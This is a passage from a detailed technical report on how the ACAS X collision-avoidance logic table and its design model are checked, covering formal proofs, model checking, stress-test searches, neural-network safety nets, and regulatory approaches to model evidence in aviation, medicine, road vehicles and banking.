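| Ordinary table, at its best noise setting | 0.01 | 875 | 93.2% |
| Robust table | 0.01 | 295 | 96.3% |
| Robust table | 0.10 | 2,900 | 83.1% |

This is good evidence that an optimised table can tolerate a design model that is wrong in both structure and numbers. At the same alert cost, the robust table had about two-thirds fewer NMACs than the ordinary one, and its alert rate was about three percentage points higher. However, the robust table's three models differed only in the amount of randomness, so the method does not guarantee protection against an error that none of them contains. The tests also used an early prototype, in encounters so dangerous that TCAS alerted in more than nine out of ten.

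Stroeve tested a much later version of ACAS Xa with pilots who always comply but vary in delay and strength. The figures are NMACs per million encounters that would have been NMACs without either system:

| Encounters | TCAS II, standard pilots | TCAS II, varied pilots | ACAS Xa, standard pilots | ACAS Xa, varied pilots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns only | 2,080 | 2,340 | 47 | 282 |
| Changes in vertical rate only | 1,800 | 2,340 | 1,600 | 2,140 |
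| Both | 3,930 | 4,630 | 3,430 | 4,890 |

ACAS Xa still performs better than TCAS in the first two kinds of encounter but does worse in the third. In every row, its NMACs increase by a larger proportion than those of TCAS. This is surprising for a system whose design model includes random delays. One possible explanation is that developers tuned the system mostly with standard pilots, but Stroeve's simulations cannot show whether they did. The public record may not help much either, since Stroeve and colleagues found little information about the pilot and noise models in the 2018 validation report for ACAS Xa.

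### How accurate the model has to be

A standard can limit the *total variation* between the model and reality, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its actual probability. The total variation between the York intruder and its less steady counterpart is 0.25, the difference between their probabilities of keeping the same row.

Errors can accumulate from step to step. Imagine running the model and reality side by side from the same state. If their total variation is at most 0.001 in every step, they can be paired so that they part company with probability at most 0.001 each time. Over 40 steps, the probability that they have parted is at most

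40 × 0.001 = 0.04.

The model's probability for any event, such as an NMAC, can therefore be wrong by up to 0.04. If the model predicts a risk of 0.02, the true risk could be anywhere from 0 to 0.06, so the prediction can't show whether the risk is within a regulator's limit of 0.02.

Guaranteeing the risk to within 0.002 requires an error of at most 0.00005 per step. Estimating one probability near 0.5 that accurately takes about 384 million independent observations, and the model has millions of states. The error must also stay within that limit whatever happened in earlier seconds. In the altitude example, the one-second histograms are identical, but after an upward acceleration of 3, the next acceleration averages 1.5 in the correlated traffic and zero in the model.

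The bound describes the worst case, in which every error makes the same event more likely. Real errors may partly cancel or have no effect on the outcome, and a regulator who insisted on using the bound would reject almost any model.

A standard based on the decision is easier to meet. In the York problem, with the intruder one column away in the same row, let *p* be the probability that it keeps its row and *q* the probability that it moves one row up, with the same probability for one row down. Levelling off leads to a collision with probability 0.7p + 0.3q, and manoeuvring with probability 0.2p + 0.8q. Manoeuvring is worthwhile if it reduces the collision probability by more than 0.015, so the condition is

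0.5p − 0.5q > 0.015, or p − q > 0.03.

In the model, p − q is 0.35. If that is roughly right, 100 recorded moves are easily enough to show that the true difference is above 0.03. The assessor does not need a precise estimate of *p*. States with smaller margins need more data, although slight errors near the threshold do little harm.

This standard supports only a claim about the advisory. It would not justify quoting the design model's predicted risk as the system's real risk, because the York table can recommend the right action and still underestimate the cost.

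### Learning from advisories in service

Aircraft transmit their RAs to radars on the ground, so the pilot model can be tested continuously after approval. The American recordings came from a monitoring programme of this kind. Stroeve cites an estimate of about 3.4 RAs a day, or one every 7,259 flight hours, in the busiest part of European airspace, so three months of recordings would provide about 310.

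About 310 advisories in three months are enough to notice a substantial change in how often pilots ignore them. If pilots normally ignore 10 per cent, analysts would expect about 31 cases in that period. A rise to 15 per cent would produce about 47, well outside the usual variation.

ACAS Xa will slow the collection of RAs, since it reduced their number by about 60 per cent in one European validation. If every aircraft in that airspace switched to it, collecting 310 RAs would take more than seven months. The motion model does not have this problem, because it can be tested on ordinary traffic without any advisory. American radars recorded 5.8 million encounters in 90 days for one encounter model.

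For each new RA, an analyst could start from the situation just before the advisory and record the probability the design model assigned to the pilot's response and the intruder's movements. Calibration and likelihood scores would then accumulate separately for climbs, descents and reversals.

When the scores get worse, engineers have to decide what to change. An FAA presentation lists three adjustable parts of ACAS X: the transition probabilities and belief weights, the costs used to compute the table, and the costs added in flight. A change in pilot delay belongs in the transition probabilities. Engineers could compensate for it by adjusting the costs instead, but that adjustment would be wrong if the delays changed again.

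Engineers should act when an estimate moves outside the range covered by the robustness tests, and before a foreseeable change such as a new sensor or procedure. For example, some Airbus aircraft can already follow resolution advisories automatically. If that became common, the pilot delay assumed in the model would be too long and too variable for much of the fleet.

If recorded behaviour differs from the model, engineers can first compute a trial table without installing it, which takes little work compared with getting a new table approved. Replacing the installed table makes sense if the trial table gives different advisories in situations that occur, and if the reduction in risk or unnecessary alerts is large enough to justify repeating the comparison and the tests. Engineers and regulators should agree on those thresholds before they see the monitoring results, because afterwards they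 may have a reason to explain the results away.

If monitoring shows that fewer pilots are following their advisories, training or automatic responses would probably prevent more collisions than a new table. In Stroeve's simulations, whether pilots responded made far more difference than the choice between TCAS II and ACAS Xa.

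## Checking the policy without relying on average performance

A policy can perform well on average and still give a dangerous advisory in a rare encounter, because rare encounters hardly change the average. Some researchers have looked for such advisories by comparing the logic table with mathematical proofs or by calculating the probability of unwanted events from the design model. Others have used search algorithms to look for collisions in simulation. Each method makes its own assumptions, which limit the faults it can find.

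### Proving an advisory safe

A group at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities worked with the ACAS X development team to find out which advisories are provably safe. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, describes the method and its first trial. In place of the design model, the group assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, that one's own aircraft does not turn, and that the system has the exact position and speed of both aircraft. They also assumed that a pilot told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute accelerates upwards at a quarter of a g or more until the aircraft is climbing at least that fast.

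For each advisory, they worked out a *safe region*, the set of intruder positions from which no NMAC can occur as long as the pilot complies. Suppose both aircraft are level, 8,500 feet apart and closing head-on at 800 feet per second. They will come within 500 feet horizontally after 10 seconds. The target climb rate is 25 feet per second, and a quarter of a g is about 8.04 feet per second squared. If the pilot responds at once, the aircraft will by then have climbed at least

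25 × 10 − 25² ÷ (2 × 8.04) = 211 feet.

An NMAC requires a vertical separation of 100 feet or less, so the advisory is safe against any level intruder less than 111 feet above the aircraft's current altitude. It is not provably safe against a much higher intruder, because the pilot may climb faster than the advisory requires.

If the pilot responds late, the proof has to cover the worst the pilot might do in the meantime. In the group's later work, the worst case was accelerating the wrong way at a third of a g for three seconds. In the example, the aircraft would then still be 76 feet below its starting altitude after 10 seconds, and the advisory would be provably safe only against an intruder more than 176 feet below that altitude, a boundary nearly 290 feet lower than without the delay.

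The group proved the regions correct with KeYmaera, a program for proving properties of systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proof also covers encounters in which the advisory changes, provided each new advisory is safe when the system issues it. Checking the logic table then requires only arithmetic. For each grid point, a computer looks up the table's advisory and tests whether the intruder is in that advisory's safe region.

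In the first trial, Jeannin and colleagues checked 4,461,600 head-on situations in Run 12, a version of the tables from July 2014. About 99 per cent passed. In 11,524 of the others, the intruder was too close for any advisory to work, but in 32,782 a different advisory would have been provably safe.

The next comparison covered the whole grid of Run 13, apart from one recently added advisory. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked 648,591,384,375 points. With a three-second pilot delay, about 15.2 billion of these (2.3 per cent) were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was not provably safe but another one was. The remaining 97.7 per cent include points where no advisory could be proved safe, so the group did not prove 97.7 per cent of the table safe.

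Counterexamples were slightly more common, at 2.4 per cent, when the pilot responded immediately. This is because a point counts as a counterexample only if a safe alternative exists, and a faster response makes more alternatives provably safe.

Neither percentage measures collision risk, because every grid point counts equally, including ones that aircraft almost never reach, such as a climb at 10,000 feet per minute. The proof also assumes that the pilot follows the same advisory indefinitely, while ACAS X can strengthen or reverse it a second later. Jeannin and colleagues say that ACAS X would have done so in many of their counterexamples.

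### What the counterexamples led to

In one counterexample, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet away horizontally and 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate, and the horizontal distance is shrinking by 180 feet per second. Without an advisory, the two aircraft would reach the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still far apart horizontally, and would be about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they passed each other after 22 seconds.

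The table's advisory was "do not climb". An aircraft that immediately starts to level off gains another 155 feet. The intruder descends about 1,110 feet in 22 seconds, so the two aircraft are 67 feet apart vertically when they meet. The advisory therefore turns a safe crossing into an NMAC.

The main cause was the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet. Stopping the climb would seem sensible if the estimate was about 12 seconds, because the aircraft would be at the same altitude then. The developers therefore began to improve the timing estimates. An average NMAC rate would not have shown them which part of the system to change.

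In other counterexamples, the table gave no advisory. In one, the intruder was 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet above, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. If the pilot climbed during the next second, even the strongest descend advisory then available would come too late. It is less clear whether this is a fault, because ACAS X deliberately accepts some risk to avoid unnecessary alerts, while the proof requires safety even if the pilot does the worst thing possible.

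Jeannin and colleagues turned counterexamples into simulation tests for the developers. They also discussed using the safe regions in ACAS X itself. Engineers could add a prohibitive penalty for unsafe advisories when computing the table, add a similar penalty in flight, or have the software replace an unsafe advisory just before the pilot hears it.

### Between the grid points

The comparison with Run 13 does not cover the space between grid points, where aircraft nearly always are. The software interpolates the stored costs there, and can choose an advisory that is not the best one at any neighbouring grid point. The costs below are invented.

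| Advisory | Cost at one grid point | Cost at the next | Cost halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Descend | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Level off | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Checking only the two grid points would cover "climb" and "descend" but miss "level off", which the pilot would hear halfway between them. The safe regions apply everywhere, but working out which advisories can occur inside each of the billions of cells is the hard part. Jeannin and colleagues proposed a method for this but had not yet carried it out.

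They had also left out intruders that manoeuvre, a serious omission because intruders often do. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the encounter as a game between the pilot of one's own aircraft and the pilot of the intruder. The first pilot chooses an acceleration, and the intruder then chooses another, vertically in one version and by changing course in the other. For each version, they prove that under stated conditions the first pilot has a manoeuvre that avoids an NMAC whatever the intruder does.

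The proof needs a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, since no strategy works against an aircraft that is more agile in every respect. The conclusion is also weaker in one way than that of the earlier proof, which covers every response that complies with the advisory. Cleaveland and colleagues prove only that a suitable response exists, and the pilot still has to choose it.

### Calculating probabilities from the design model

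A proof about the worst case does not show how likely that case is. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), at NASA's Ames Research Center, used *probabilistic model checking* in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. This method calculates the probability of an event from every state of a model. They rebuilt the design model of the 2011 prototype from its published description and used the model to compute a logic table. Keeping the table fixed, they applied the backward calculation that Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos use for a fixed policy. Because this calculation covers every state, it includes events that random simulation would probably miss.

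From the worst starting state, 40 seconds before a possible collision, the probability of an NMAC was about 7 in 10,000. If the pilot always responded at once, it fell to about 2 in 100 million. Nearly all the NMACs in the model therefore came from pilots who responded late or not at all.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also looked for moments when the system gives no alert even though the probability of an NMAC exceeds 10 per cent. This was certain to happen if two level aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in altitude and no more than about 12 seconds from meeting. But aircraft rarely got into that position, and from 40 seconds out, the probability of such a missing alert was at most 0.3 per cent.

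A third check concerned *split advisories*, in which the system alerts, goes quiet and then alerts again. In one example, the system told a descending pilot to climb, withdrew the advisory two seconds later and, a second after that, told the pilot to descend. This may happen because, in the prototype, reversing an advisory carries the same penalty as a new alert, but a second of silence earns a tiny reward. Going quiet before reversing is therefore penalized slightly less than reversing directly, although it is probably more confusing for the pilot. No one intended this, and an engineer who knows about it can change the penalties.

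None of these results could have shown that the design model was wrong, because the model checker takes its probabilities from the same model used to compute the table. In the York problem, the checker would confirm that the aircraft should move when the intruder is one column away in the same row, even if real intruders were the less steady kind described earlier, for which levelling off is better.

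The finding about late pilots has the same limitation, because the design model's pilots respond differently from recorded ones. The general finding is probably right, since Stroeve's separate simulations also support it, but the figures of 7 in 10,000 and 2 in 100 million apply only to the model's pilots.

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's software allows the check to use different probabilities from the table, such as ones estimated from recordings, but in these experiments they changed only the grid.

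### How the grid and the costs interact

Changing the grid revealed faults caused by rounding. The prototype's table had an average NMAC probability of 4.85 in 10,000 on a grid twice as fine as its own in each direction, and 2.90 in 10,000 on a much finer one. A simulation of nearly 39 million encounters without a grid gave about 2.5 in 10,000. Coarse grids exaggerated the risk, which fits the false randomness that rounding adds.

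When von Essen and Giannakopoulou refined the grid and kept the prototype's costs, the new tables were better by the design model's measure, total expected cost, but they alerted less and had significantly more NMACs. The finer tables could better predict when an alert was unnecessary, and with those costs it was optimal to use this ability to reduce alerts. An engineer who had chosen the costs based on the coarse table's behavior would have to choose them again.

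They therefore suggested starting from the required performance. An engineer sets limits on NMACs, alerts, reversals and strengthened advisories, and an algorithm tries different costs until it finds a table that meets them all or proves that none exists on that grid. In their experiments, the search needed at most slightly more than 100 tables. With the prototype's performance as the limit, refining all three parts of the grid produced tables with about 17 per cent fewer NMACs. Refining only the altitude steps reduced NMACs by about 15 per cent and required far less storage.

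This makes the choice of costs easier to defend, because a regulator can discuss a limit on unnecessary alerts more easily than a penalty of 0.01. However, the algorithm evaluates each table on the design model, so a table that meets the limits there may not meet them in real traffic. The result also depended on the choice of grid. One table was at least as good as the prototype's in every respect on the grid used to choose it, but on a finer grid it alerted slightly more often than the prototype's, while still having fewer NMACs.

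### Searching for likely failures

A simulator can test the complete software, including the tracker and the costs added in flight, but random sampling rarely produces an NMAC. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues tested prototypes supplied by the FAA, using a search algorithm to find NMACs more quickly.

A simulator draws its random events from a number generator, and the same starting number, or *seed*, always produces the same events. The search algorithm chooses the seed for each second of the encounter. It gives a complete encounter a high score if it ends in an NMAC and otherwise a higher score the closer the aircraft came, and it subtracts points for improbable movements. Over thousands of attempts, it concentrates on the most promising sequences, and then it returns the best one. Without the penalty for improbable movements, it would mostly find encounters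 in which the pilots swerve into each other at the last moment, which no system can prevent.

Lee's group ran the search from 100 starting situations with two aircraft and found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18. With three aircraft, the search found an NMAC in 25 of 100. The algorithm tried up to 2,000 versions of each encounter and kept the worst plausible one, so these counts are not failure rates.

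In encounters between two aircraft, several failures occurred because the aircraft crossed in altitude after the advisory but before the pilot responded. For example, a pilot told to climb while above the intruder was below it when the climb began. Other failures required sudden, aggressive manoeuvres, or a pilot who did the opposite of the advisory before complying. Lee and colleagues considered these extremely unlikely. They thought the simulator overstated the likelihood of sudden manoeuvres because its pilots, unlike real ones, received no traffic warning before the first advisory.

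The most useful finding came from encounters with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, sending one up and the other down. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others should stay level while they go round it. In some simulated encounters, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, so all were told to stay level and none moved out of the way. In the simulator's model, one such encounter was several billion times more likely than another failure in which an aircraft was squeezed between two others. The developers already knew that this could happen, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

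A search like this can find the effects of a wrong design model because the simulator has its own model of how aircraft fly. But the accuracy of its ranking of failures depends on the simulator's model, and it can find only failures the simulator can produce. Here every simulated pilot obeyed exactly five seconds after a first advisory and three seconds after a later one, and the sensors had no errors. The search therefore could not have found a failure that occurs only with a slower pilot or a noisy altimeter.

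### Searching for failures that TCAS avoids

The differential version of the search can find encounters where the new system does worse than the incumbent, even if it does better on average. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators with the same seeds, one using ACAS X and the other TCAS. The algorithm searched for encounters that ended in an NMAC with ACAS X but a wide miss with TCAS.

A search for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not tried 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best results from each. Of these 27,000 encounters, 28 ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with ACAS X but not with TCAS. A second search with the roles reversed found 39 in which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not. The 28 came from 10 starting situations and the 39 from 22, so the encounters are too closely related to give a reliable ratio. The counts are consistent with random simulations in which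 ACAS X was safer overall, but the searches are useful for the individual encounters they found.

In one encounter, the aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 4,200 feet per minute. TCAS issued no alert, and they passed safely. ACAS X issued advisories for both pilots to level off, but the aircraft passed through each other's altitude before they could do so. It then strengthened the same advisories, which brought the aircraft back together. In other encounters, an aircraft turned while climbing or descending fast, and ACAS X alerted too late to prevent an NMAC, while TCAS alerted earlier and prevented it.

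Lee and colleagues regard these failures as a drawback of the later alerts that make ACAS X less of a nuisance. The failures were all rare, but they resemble the weaknesses that SESAR found when intruders climbed or descended fast and that Stroeve found when aircraft combined turns with changes in vertical rate. A quirk of one simulator is unlikely to explain all three results.

The search cannot find faults that both systems share. If a slow pilot causes an NMAC with both ACAS X and TCAS, the encounter gets a poor score and the algorithm searches elsewhere. An assessor should therefore also run the ordinary version of the search, which counts every NMAC.

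### York's search for difficult encounters

Zou and colleagues in York searched for starting situations in which a collision is likely, rather than for the single most likely path to a collision. They described each encounter by nine numbers, such as the speeds of both aircraft and how closely they would pass. A *genetic algorithm* began with 200 random encounters and simulated each one 100 times with different disturbances. It gave the highest scores to encounters with the most collisions and closest misses, then combined and slightly altered the highest-scoring ones to produce the next 200. Five rounds, or 100,000 simulations, took about five minutes on a laptop.

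Most of the worst encounters were approaches from behind, with one aircraft climbing and the other descending. About 80 to 90% of simulations of such an encounter ended in a collision, compared with less than 5% for a head-on encounter. This is possibly because the aircraft close so slowly that the logic estimates little risk even when they are near each other. A small disturbance can then push them together before the logic issues an alert.

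Zou and colleagues had no access to the real ACAS Xu, so they tested their own reconstruction, built from published reports, and the fault may exist only there. But the proposed cause is specific enough for the developers to check, because it concerns how the design model reduces the geometry of an encounter to a time. The York group also warn that their search gives no statistical confidence, so a search that finds no faults may have missed some.

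### Replacing the table with a neural network

All these methods assume that the aircraft carries the table, but for some variants the table may be too big. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the table of turning advisories for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after developers reduced it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. A network stores far fewer numbers and calculates an approximate answer from them, so it gets some entries wrong.

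A *safety net* corrects those errors. Engineers run the network at every grid point, compare its advisory with the table's, and store the correct advisory wherever the two differ. In flight, the software checks this list first and uses the network only if the situation is not in it. Christensen and colleagues tested this on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS gives turning advisories and VCAS vertical ones. Well-chosen networks matched at least 97 per cent of the table's entries without correction. For HCAS, which has about 2.15 million grid points, the list would need at most about 65,000 entries. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for HCAS, and more than ten times smaller for VCAS.

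The full state spaces of ACAS Xa and Xu are up to 10,000 times larger than those of the test systems, so the results do not yet show that a safety net would fit in a real aircraft. Other ways of checking networks also have limits. Researchers have proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, but Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification tools in which no tool was both exhaustive and able to handle large problems.

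The outputs of a safety net have been described as 100 per cent correct, meaning that the advisory matches the table at every grid point. This adds a step to the argument for approval. Engineers accept the network because it matches the table, and they accept the table because it performs at least as well as the incumbent or, for unmanned aircraft, keeps the risk ratio below a limit. They also accept the design model because of that performance. If the model has led to a bad advisory in the table, the safety net will reproduce it, even where the network alone would have given a better one.

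A network that matches the table at every grid point may still behave differently in flight. The best networks in the study learned only which advisory has the lowest cost, not the costs themselves, but ACAS X needs the costs of all the advisories to allow for uncertainty about the intruder's position. In the earlier York example, the intruder was probably three rows above but possibly two, and averaging the costs made the aircraft move down. A network that outputs only "level off" for the first position and "move down" for the second provides no costs to average. If the system uses the advisory for the more probable position, the aircraft stays level.

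Engineers can train the network on the costs instead, but in the VCAS tests, smaller networks trained this way made at least ten times as many errors. Engineers would also have to check the accuracy of the costs, in addition to which advisory the network ranks best.

An earlier version of the safety net checked whole regions between grid points instead of single points. It covered only aircraft that flew at two fixed speeds and had already reached the moment of possible conflict, and even this took 304,000 regions. Until someone checks a full-size system this way, a regulator would need to test the complete network in simulation again rather than rely only on the table's results.

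### Which method finds which fault

The table below assumes that engineers apply each method to the version they intend to install. It includes two simpler checks discussed earlier, recomputing the policy table with independent software and comparing checksums. None of these methods compares the design model's probabilities with recordings, so a method can reveal an error in the model only if the error leads to a bad advisory that the method can recognise.

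| Method | Wrong model | Wrong costs | Solver error | Interpolation error | Corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof compared with the table | If an advisory becomes unsafe on the flight paths covered | Finds unsafe advice or silence, but not unnecessary alerts | If an advisory becomes unsafe | Not if it checks only grid points | If an advisory becomes unsafe |
| Model checking with the design model | No | Yes, if someone asks about the resulting behaviour | If it changes a probability that engineers can check independently | Yes, with a finer grid | If it noticeably changes a calculated probability |
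| Adaptive stress testing or genetic algorithm | If it causes a failure in the simulator | If it causes a failure in the simulator | If the search reaches a resulting failure | If the search reaches a resulting failure | If the search reaches a resulting failure |
| Differential stress testing | Only where the incumbent does better | Only where the incumbent does better | Only where the incumbent does better | Only where the incumbent does better | Only where the incumbent does better |
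| Checking a network against the table at every grid point | No | No | No | No | Finds errors in the network, but not in the table |
| Recomputing the table independently | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Checksum | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the damage came after the original checksum |

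## Rules that ask for evidence about the model itself

The published requirements for ACAS Xa do not include a comparison of the design model's probabilities with recordings. Regulators in medicine, road transport and banking do ask for evidence about models, and aviation bodies are writing rules for machine learning. A rule that applies only to installed software or submitted evidence may not cover the design model, because that model is not installed and the committees judged ACAS Xa on simulations run with other models.

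### Learning assurance in aviation

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, assumes that engineers write requirements and then write code to meet them. A neural network does not fit this process because its behaviour comes from training examples, and engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements. In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), compared existing standards with the way engineers develop machine learning and outlined what a new standard would need.

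EASA calls its approach *learning assurance*. A developer has to show that the training data are accurate and represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and that the trained model performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA also asks for verification against a formal specification and evidence of stable behaviour in unusual conditions. Engineers usually draw their development process as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes a W.

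EASA's reason for these demands applies equally to ACAS X. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) argued that one cannot separate a machine-learning model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. The behaviour of a logic table is likewise inseparable from the transition probabilities and costs used to compute the table.

None of this was binding by September 2026. EASA's guidance is a concept paper, last issued in March 2024 as a second issue. EASA proposed a third issue in June 2026 and took comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposed issue extends the guidance to symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge, and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy by trial and error.

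Formal rulemaking has a narrower scope so far. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the separate branches of aviation law. EASA's terms of reference for this work list holders of equipment authorisations among those affected, and manufacturers of collision-avoidance units need such an authorisation.

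The industry standard, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, has been slow to appear. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE has also given a target of 31 December 2026, and Christensen and colleagues still described the standard as forthcoming in 2026. Its title has also varied. The committee's slides refer to equipment "implemented with Machine Learning", while EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) refers to products "Implementing AI". The second phrase could cover more than the first, and the difference might matter for a computed table.

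### Whether a computed table counts as machine learning

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe machine learning as a way to build functions "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". The logic table fits neither description well. The solver calculated its entries from stated probabilities and costs; it did not infer them from examples, and no programmer wrote them.

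Reinforcement learning is a closer match. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes it as a machine-learning technique in which an agent takes actions, observes the results and learns from a reward signal until it finds an optimal policy. Dynamic programming also finds an optimal policy, but it calculates the expected cost of each action without trying any of them.

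The York problem shows how little this can matter. With the intruder one column away in the same row, dynamic programming gives moving up a cost of exactly 2,300. A learning program could instead simulate the move 10,000 times and average the costs. The average would usually fall within about 80 of 2,300. The same method would usually put levelling off within about 100 of 3,900, so the program would also choose moving up. Both programs rely on the assumption that the intruder keeps its row half the time. If that is wrong, both tables are wrong in the same way, but a rule limited to learned policies would apply to only one of them.

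EASA's draft would probably require evidence about the model used to train the learned version. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary, developers would have to show that the data, scenarios or knowledge behind a system are correct, complete and representative. In reinforcement learning, the scenarios come from the simulation in which the agent trains, which here would be the design model.

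A manufacturer that computed its table by dynamic programming could argue that the rules do not apply. The AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some systems that only speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and dynamic programming has been one since the 1950s. A regulator could reply that engineers estimated parts of the model from data. It could also cite Katz and colleagues, who write that the approach behind ACAS X arose with modern machine-learning techniques and faster computers. As currently worded, the proposals for supervised and unsupervised learning probably do not cover the table. It is unclear whether the guidance on reinforcement learning does.

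A neural network that replaces the table clearly counts as machine learning, but the evidence it needs only has to trace back to the table. Christensen and colleagues describe an argument in which the table is the formal specification, so a developer who shows that the network agrees with the table at every grid point has verified every requirement. A practical obstacle is that researchers have shown machine learning can fit the conventional development standards up to Level C in selected applications, while ACAS Xa requires the stricter Level B.

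EASA's position on software tools might apply to the solver. The conference paper proposes that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Simulating the finished table is hardly a full verification, since most entries will never affect a simulated encounter. Recomputing the table with independent software would fully verify the solver's output, but it would not test the probabilities in the model.

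### Medicine: influence and consequence

American medical regulators consider what a model is used for. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a method for deciding how much evidence is needed for a simulation used to support a claim about a medical device. The FDA recognises the standard, and its 2023 guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, builds on V&V 40. The guidance is not binding and covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms.

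An assessor first states the question to be decided and the model's exact role in answering it, which V&V 40 calls the *context of use*. The assessor then rates the *model risk*, which has two components. *Influence* is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and *consequence* is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Suppose a manufacturer of hip implants simulates eight sizes of a stem to find the one most likely to break, then tests that size in a laboratory. The simulation has moderate influence, because it determines which size is tested but does not replace the test. If the manufacturer skips the laboratory and submits only the simulation, its influence is high. The consequence of an error is similar in both cases, because a broken stem means another operation. If the manufacturer uses the same software to predict when the carrying case will wear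 out, the consequence of an error is small and a rough check is enough.

Higher risk requires more evidence. V&V 40 divides credibility into 13 factors, including errors from programming and the numerical grid, the accuracy of the inputs, and how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use. The assessor sets a goal for each factor before collecting evidence. A comparison with one laboratory specimen might be enough at low risk, but at high risk the assessor might want many specimens tested over the full range of loads, with stated uncertainties for both the measurements and the simulation.

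The FDA proposed the same two ratings for AI in a January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*. The draft would apply when a company uses AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The company would write a plan describing, among other things, the data used to train and test the model, and could discuss the plan with the FDA beforehand.

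Neither FDA document applies to a model used only in development. If engineers use simulation to shape a stem, test the finished stem in a laboratory and submit only the test results, the FDA has no simulation to assess. The 2025 draft explicitly excludes drug discovery, so a company may use any model to find a molecule, as long as other evidence shows that the drug is safe and effective.

This is a good precedent for judging ACAS X only by its policy, but a laboratory can test a stem more thoroughly than a simulator can test a logic table. Engineers know roughly which load is worst for a stem and can apply it until the metal breaks, whereas a logic table contains a separate choice for each of millions of states, and nobody knows in advance which is worst. Drug trials are a closer parallel because they also miss rare harms, so regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval.

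### Road vehicles: evidence about the simulator

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, let manufacturers use simulation as part of the evidence for approval. A manufacturer that does so must show that the simulation is credible. It has to document where the input data came from, check the code and the numerical errors, find which inputs affect the results most, compare the simulation with physical tests, and state the remaining uncertainty.

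UN rules contain similar requirements. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, allows simulation for situations that are hard to create on a track, but the manufacturer must show that the results agree with physical tests. Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, has an annex on the credibility of simulation tools.

These rules apply to the model used for testing. For ACAS Xa, they would cover the encounter model and the simulated pilots and sensors, but not the design model. They would still have been useful, because Stroeve found that a common shortcut for altimeter errors favoured ACAS Xa over TCAS II, and that the 2018 validation report gave little information about its pilot and noise models. A credibility assessment like the EU's would have required the developers to justify both.

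A car manufacturer may train its driving software in the same simulator that it later uses for approval. The rules for the simulator then also cover the design model, because the two are the same program, but the test is less independent of the training. ACAS X, by contrast, uses separate models for design and testing, and no requirement applies to either.

### Banking: a definition that includes design

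American banking guidance comes closest to covering a model like the one behind ACAS X. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model validation. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. The definition excludes software that follows fixed rules, but only if no such theory underlies its "design or use".

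Suppose a bank calculates a table of credit limits from a statistical model of who will default, then installs only the table. The installed software only looks up a number, but statistical theory underlies its design, so the exclusion does not apply. The ACAS X table would not qualify for the exclusion for the same reason, while the handwritten rules of TCAS II might well qualify.

The guidance divides validation into three parts. The review of *conceptual soundness* includes the assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' qualitative judgements. *Outcomes analysis* compares the model's output with what happened. *Ongoing monitoring* checks for changes that make the model less reliable. For the credit table, reviewers would therefore compare predicted defaults with actual ones, even if the new table already loses less money than the old one. They may compare a model with other models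 where a theoretical review is impractical, but the guidance treats outcomes analysis as a separate part.

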